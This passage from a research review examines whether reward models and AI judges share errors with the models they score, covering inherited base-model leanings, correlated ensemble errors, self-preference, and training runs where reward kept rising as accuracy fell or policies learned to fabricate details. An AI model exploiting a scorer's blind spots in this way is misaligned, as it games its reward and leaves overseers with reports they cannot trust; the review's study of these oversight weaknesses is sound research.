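Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on the saved copies.

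With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model had raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The preference data thus made the two rankings more similar but did not eliminate the difference between them.

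The team trained further pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data and had largely disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

The difference between base models was more persistent in two other cases. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training did not narrow its gap with the Llama-based one, even with the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their design keeps the layer that predicts words and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write, so it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Nobody has yet tested that explanation separately.

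The in-house models may likewise have kept more of their base models' traits than usual, because the team trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Commercial developers can also collect more data. Meta used 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, over ten times as many as the largest set in the retraining experiments.

Because the data and settings were identical, the remaining gap must come from the base models, including their size and vocabulary. This is good evidence that a scorer can inherit a latent assumption not stated in its preference data. But the experiments covered only two kinds of value and one-word answers, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. A Llama-based generator would presumably lean the same way as a Llama-based reward model, but the team did not train a generator on the resulting scores, so the experiments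 don't show whether training would strengthen that leaning.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

An older experiment made a much smaller change to the base model and measured how it affected selection and training. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web pages. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which pages each model saw. The team then fine-tuned each model five times, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue and checking summaries for factual consistency. That gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

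The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest summarisation models picked the preferred response 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when they were used to select outputs. The team used one reward model to choose the best of n responses, then scored that choice with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model gave the choice a much higher score than models from other runs did, but a lower score than the selecting model gave it. The gap persisted at 3 billion parameters. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

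As reinforcement learning changed the policy, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its summaries, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Changing the random seed for pretraining was therefore enough to change which outputs a scorer overrates, even though it hardly changed the scorer's accuracy.

If scorers from different runs make different mistakes, combining them should help. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models to choose summaries. A larger T5 model then compared each chosen summary with one from the untuned generator.

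| Scorer used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the scorers, so it may have shared some of their errors. A PaLM 2 judge without that training also ranked the mixed ensemble first on summaries, but its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection on dialogue. Its ratings also showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

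Even in the mixed ensembles, the members shared some errors. These included the drift towards lists in dialogue. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original post. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these summaries, which had fewer specifics to get wrong. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture, web corpus and fine-tuning data, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the shared errors.

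In this experiment, reward models shared a pretraining run with each other but not with the policy. The results show that common pretraining leads scorers to make similar errors, but not that a generator from the same run would exploit those errors more easily.

### Adding more scorers

Later work has made the limits of ensembles more precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J scorers whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores leaves an error with variance

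σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers still leaves 60% of a single scorer's error variance, and no number of scorers can bring it below 50%. Selection then favors outputs where the remaining error is large. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on how far the winner's score overstates its quality. Part of that bound grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates, so going from 16 candidates to 256 raises that part by about 41%.

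Disagreement among scorers does not reveal the errors they share. For J scorers whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as ρ rises. If every scorer overrates confident answers by one point, the scores look the same as they would if confident answers were one point better, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which is true.

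When researchers measure each scorer's error against a single outside judge, even a stronger one, the judge's random mistakes enter every measurement and look like an error that all the scorers share. Using two judges with independent mistakes avoids this problem, because their random errors cancel when researchers compare the two sets of measurements.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with suitably independent and unbiased scorers, training approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of scorers. Real ensembles often don't meet these conditions. The paper points out that their members often start from the same base model and can therefore make correlated errors.

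Two training experiments suggest that mixing model families in the scorer may not be enough to prevent feedback loops. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average verdict of evaluators from four families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. One of the four evaluators was the generator itself, so this was not a clean test of outside scorers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen-based reward model and one from a reward model of another family. The policy beat its starting model in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% when it was trained on the Qwen-based reward model alone. Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much mixing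 them can help.

### When a different starting point helps less

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a scorer with a different starting point from the policy made a worse trainer, which suggests that common origins can help as well as harm. The paper mainly presents a benchmark for reward models. To test whether a high score on it predicted success in training, they used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. This policy is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

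The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks before PPO. A version the institute had trained by DPO on one of the same preference datasets averaged 60.3, a rough guide to what good preference training can achieve. The team also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy. In the table, "Tulu data" and "Skywork data" are two sets of preference pairs.

| Reward model's starting point and data | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
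|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B; Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B; deliberately poor models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best at choosing among the policy's responses. But training with them raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine in the first row. In closely matched runs, with both datasets and the same learning rate and number of passes, the Tulu-based reward model brought the policy's average to 60.4, while the two based on Llama Instruct brought it to 54.5 and 55.8.

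The Llama Instruct reward models were better at selecting among the untrained policy's outputs, so accuracy on those outputs cannot explain this result. Something must have gone wrong as the policy moved away from them, but the experiment does not show what. The scale of the scores may be responsible. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving the KL weight β, so a reward model with an unusual range of scores effectively changes the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, which rules out only a modest mismatch in scale.

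The team's word for this result, "lineage", could also mislead, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. They differ in their post-training, which the Allen Institute did for Tulu and Meta did for Instruct. All 17 scorers therefore had the same base model as the generator, and the experiment compares very closely related models with slightly more distant ones. The team could not easily include Qwen or Gemma, because using a reward model with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) complicates PPO, and it tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer.

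Because the outcome measure is an average over nine tasks, it could also hide a growing blind spot, as in the filtering example. The result is still useful to developers. Malik and colleagues advise them to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished scorer.

A scorer from another model family can also produce better policies. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewarded responses according to how predictable they were to another model, without human labels or known answers. Using a Gemma model as the scorer produced better policies than a reward based on the generator's own confidence. Unlike in the PPO runs, neither reward came from preference data, and the outside scorer was compared with the generator itself.

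### Crossing generators with scorers

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a generator gains from having a related scorer. They used small models from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, both as generators and as the bases of reward models. They trained all the reward models on one pool of comparisons, to which the three generators had contributed equally. The Qwen-based reward model was more accurate than the others on equal data, so they also trained a version on only 3,000 pairs to match the others' accuracy. Two larger reward models provided the reference score used in place of true quality.

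Relative to the reference, reward models scored responses from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. Malik and colleagues had found a similar bias by ranking responses from eight models to 977 prompts. In the newer study, every reward model also overrated responses to which its own base model assigned high probability, and the effect was stronger within a family. A positive c in the previous section's formula would produce this pattern.

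Yet this favour made the scorer almost no easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues measured the share of each rise in the reward model's score that the reference did not confirm. In best-of-n selection with up to 256 candidates, this share differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between related and unrelated pairs, and by 0.6 points when the scorers were equally accurate. The favour was already present in single responses and barely changed with selection, so it acted much like the fixed bonus described earlier, which cancels out in selection.

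The reinforcement learning results were similar but less precise. At equal distance from the starting model, the estimated difference between related and unrelated pairs was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +10. The amount of preference data mattered far more. In best-of-64 selection, the unconfirmed share fell from 42% with 5,000 preference pairs to 17% with 80,000.

The choice of scorer still had a large effect on what the policies learned. The team asked the policies ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

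| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen-based reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, and both policies invented more after training on it. The Llama-based one favoured answers that explained how to look something up, and both policies learned to avoid answering. The Qwen policy already invented details often and the Qwen-based scorer rewarded this, so training amplified a blind spot they shared. But the Llama policy also invented more under that scorer, so a shared base model was not necessary for the effect. In the Llama–Llama pair, a shared base model did not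 preserve the policy's habit of fabrication.

The reinforcement-learning runs can't establish whether these opposite preferences come from the inherited values that Christian and colleagues found, because they used only one reward model from each family. The two models also differed in how much data they were trained on, with 20,000 pairs for the Llama-based one and 3,000 for the Qwen-based one.

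The study is also limited by the size of its generators and scorers, which had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and by its use of two reference models from the Qwen and Llama families. Judges from the unrelated Gemma family broadly agreed with the reference, so a strong family bias in the reference is unlikely. But if all these models shared an error, it would still count as quality.

### How both findings can hold

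A related scorer can train a generator better on average and still leave the generator's characteristic errors in place. In the filtering example, one round with the related verifier raised average accuracy from 50% to 77.2% but lowered accuracy on the blind questions to 35.7%. Suppose an unrelated verifier, less well suited to this generator, raises accuracy to 65% on both blind and ordinary questions. Training with the related verifier then gives average accuracy 12 points higher than training with the unrelated one, but almost 30 points lower on the blind questions. These numbers are invented, but a result like the one from Malik and colleagues is compatible with either outcome on the blind questions.

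Christian and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues changed the scorer's pretraining and found that its leanings and errors changed too, while the PPO runs kept the pretraining the same and changed the later training. A scorer can inherit assumptions from an early stage of training it shares with the generator. It can separately benefit from sharing more recent stages, which make the generator's style and typical answers familiar to it.

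The crossed experiment also shows that a scorer can inherit a leaning and favour related models without becoming easier for them to exploit. However, its measure was an average over general prompts, and the fabrication tests show how much such an average can miss. A sharper test, which none of these experiments ran, would first use ground truth to find the questions each base model tends to get wrong, then follow those questions through training with related and unrelated scorers.

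## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

The most direct way to find shared errors is to give many models the same questions, with known answers, and count the mistakes they have in common. This tests the first of the three claims, that models share errors. It does not show amplification, because it compares finished models and does not train a generator on a scorer's ratings.

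### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy and independent errors match on only 50%.

One measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If each question has four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. But this measure ignores how often both models get a question wrong.

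Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures that. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and let a₁ and a₂ be their accuracies. Then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

An error consistency of 0 means that two models' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they overlap completely. A weakness of this measure is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

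Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It keeps the formula for k but changes both terms:

c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · the average over questions of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, n is the number of options, and p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The factor 1/(n − 1) is the chance that two models choosing at random among the wrong options pick the same one.

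Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. They choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.60 |
| Error consistency | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 76% | 65% | 0.31 |

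If the models never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would still be 0.13, because they fail together on 10 questions, compared with the 4 expected by chance. The models may have learned the same misconceptions, or those questions may simply be hard.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, respectively. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

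In a regression on the Hugging Face models, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and the architecture is often unknown, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. The coefficients also imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on HELM, where accuracy therefore predicted shared errors much better than a shared developer did.

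Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

The team then graded models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the correct answers. A model's measured accuracy then equals its true accuracy, plus the share of questions on which it and the judge give the same wrong answer, minus the share on which only the model is right. For example, if a judge is 80% accurate, a model is 60% accurate, they give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and only the model is right on 5%, the model's measured accuracy is 65%. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated models less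 accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Similar models as judges and teachers

Grading against a judge's own answers could exaggerate the problem, because a judge that sees a written answer may recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested prompted judges using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, selected because they also make sense without the options. Their 39 models answered each question both as multiple choice and as free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

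The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge reversed their order.

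These results support the second claim, that a scorer favours related outputs, and extend it from a judge's own outputs to those of any model that makes similar errors. But the results are correlations. To establish the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues know of no easy way to do that.

The same team studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small teacher model, fine-tuned for a task, labels the training data for a larger student model. The team trained 12 teacher–student pairs on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. Students gained less on tasks where their errors already resembled the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the initial accuracy gap.

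A teacher model can teach a student more when the two make different errors. On test questions that the teacher got right but the student would have got wrong even after training on ground truth, the student trained by the teacher was right 42% of the time. This is the only result in the section that involves training one model on another's judgments. The team ran a single round of training and measured overall accuracy, so they found that similarity between teacher and student is associated with smaller gains, but not that shared errors become more common.

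Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, another collection of difficult tasks. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. If the trend continues, replacing a scorer with an equally capable one from another developer will help less as models improve.

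### Newer models and the effect of mixing families

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same pattern in 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

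Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Estimates based on how often each pair of models failed together gave only about 2%. The count is small, and the models may have given different wrong answers, but a scorer drawn from this pool could not have solved any of the 17 problems itself.

Lower correlation between families also translates into surprisingly few extra errors caught. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the reason. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

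p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

In one study, researchers trained simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. Errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the cross-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs again had a lower error correlation but jointly accepted slightly more false claims (8.9%, compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs), partly because they included some less accurate models. A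 developer may therefore gain more from choosing a more accurate scorer than from choosing one from a different family.

Panels of judges also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and at that correlation nine judges are worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on those items but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full set.

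### Scorers with a different design

A decision model returns only a probability for each permitted answer, whereas a language-model judge usually generates reasoning before its answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether this difference led to different errors. They compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The models applied written criteria to essays, dialogues and other texts from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

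Language-model judges were tested on the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven sets of texts rated on graded scales. They repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with an expected 50%. The expected rate is based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's errors, compared with an expected 48%. As a result, sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

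Models with different designs can still share origins. Perplexity built the Decider by fine-tuning a Qwen model, and the released training code uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label synthetic examples. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data.

Some of the confident errors may be defensible. Of the items behind Jev's errors, 72 had more than one rater, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their data cannot separate these explanations from shared training. All five models were scorers, so the experiment does not show whether any of them would share as many errors with a generator as with another scorer.

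### Difficulty, ambiguity and wrong answer keys

Question difficulty is the most serious alternative explanation for the leaderboard results. Like N-version programs, models with nothing in common will still fail together on the harder questions. Neither CAPA nor the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong corrects for difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the original study, reanalysed both leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation between models, and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

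But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the data has the same blind spot, it treats the questions in that blind spot as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation almost vanished, and it returned as they added other developers' models. They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the matter. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they found clusters that followed developers and model families rather than subject matter, which is better evidence that the errors have a common origin. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement, so more data of the same kind will not resolve the dispute.

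Measuring difficulty independently of the models' answers avoids circularity. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by the disagreement among its 100 human labels. The panel's accuracy was 72%, about 22 points lower than nine independent judges would have reached. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with finer categories. Ambiguous items therefore account for little of the gap on this task, though an item that people find easy may still be hard for every language model.

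The cause of shared failures matters to a developer mainly because it affects which fix will work. A scorer that fails on the same hard questions as the generator will miss the generator's errors on them, whether or not the two share a base model. But if the failures are due to the questions' difficulty, an unrelated scorer of equal ability will also fail on them.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, which makes random choice too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead uses the wrong answers that 36 other models gave to the same question as the baseline for each pair of models. Pairs whose writing differed more in structure, measured by how well a file compressor could shrink their responses together, shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was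 modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Because this baseline removes errors that most models make, it can identify pairs that are unusually alike but can't measure the errors that all the models share.

Wrong answer keys distort measurements of shared errors most when the models are accurate. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. Two models that answer every question correctly will be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their answers will match each time. Two weaker models will also make many real errors, which dilute the effect. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the apparent rise in shared errors as models become more capable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability? (2025)* found that faulty questions caused most of the apparent errors on most of the older benchmarks it audited.

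The official answer to a question isn't necessarily wrong when models agree on a different one. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes hand checks of three questions on which models disagreed with the answer key. Only one had independent evidence that its label was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed one of its wrong options twice.

Gorbett and colleagues found shared errors without relying on an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. On three benchmarks, they used these contradictions to show that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false. The method requires each pair to contain exactly one true claim, and it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

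*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on estimating unknown quantities, with no tempting answer options to choose from. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, with no clear difference between model families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' common error by only 5.3%. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling its answers towards roughly a million. This shared tendency explained about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average error from question to question, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

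## Tests of how judges and verifiers treat related models' outputs

To test whether a scorer favours related models' outputs, researchers have to compare its ratings of those outputs with another measure of quality. Counting shared mistakes does not reveal such favouritism. Most of these studies concern self-preference, a language-model judge's tendency to overrate its own responses.

### Recognition and familiarity

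Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries without telling them who wrote each one. For any two of these models, the average scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1. The sum would have been exactly 1 if the two judges had agreed about quality, so at least one judge in each pair must have overrated its own work.

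Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models recognised their own writing. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and this trend held for versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

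Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that familiarity causes self-preference. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own. They compared judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the judge had written the response. Several Llama models later showed the same tendency. If familiarity is the cause, the bias should extend to any generator whose text the judge can easily predict, as the log-probability term in the theoretical model implies.

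GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in this study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so an unrelated judge that had learned to favour the stronger model's style might have made similar mistakes. The team could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test the familiarity explanation on the most biased judge.

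### Better answers or the same blind spots

Questions with known answers let researchers separate justified self-preference from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified.

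But when Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with a correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were generally more likely to prefer the ones they did make. A judge can therefore be accurate on average and still do worse than chance on its own errors, much like the verifier in the filtering example.

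A model that cannot answer a question may be a poor judge of anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over the right one 60% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time, only the extra 10 percentage points count as self-preference.

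The team applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured, but the results varied widely between models and tasks.

| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
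| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On MMLU, the excess grew steadily with size across the five Qwen2.5 models, although the largest model's result is based on only 50 errors. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones, which reverses the original finding. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another language model's judgment.

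The control isolates self-preference, but it also subtracts errors that the judge shares with other models. Suppose the judge and another model both produce the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the judge accepts it equally often from either. The judge's self-preference is zero, but it is still a bad scorer for any generator that produces the claim. Roytburg and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Much of what earlier studies called self-preference may therefore have been a general failure to detect certain errors, and a training loop could still amplify those errors.

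The two teams also got different results for a possible remedy, having judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects, and Qwen judges tended to show more self-preference after reasoning.

### Comparing judges on the same responses

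Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another way to control for quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score responses from 20 other models. They treated two responses as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each model chose its own response over an equal one, and subtracted how often it chose a given response when both came from other models.

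Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear bias. The scores ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may reflect more than self-preference, because the baseline uses different responses. If most judges favour LongCat's writing style, for instance, LongCat's own preference for that style will look like bias.

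*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of judges' bias toward their own model family can mostly reflect which family writes better. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from all four families, but no judge rated its own outputs. When bias was measured as how much more support a judge gave its own family than the others, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses.

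The team therefore kept the responses fixed and compared the judges. Yi's responses received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. Qwen's received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human ratings did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items.

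These results also support the familiarity explanation. On average, a judge from the same family as the generator assigned each token of a response about twice the probability that a judge from another family did. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61% but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues do not treat 61% as the share of the effect caused by familiarity, because text that is predictable to a judge may also have qualities that the judge scores highly.

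The judges were also unreliable for a reason unrelated to family, changing their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the team swapped the order of the responses. The analysis counted these pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them.

### Labels and authorship

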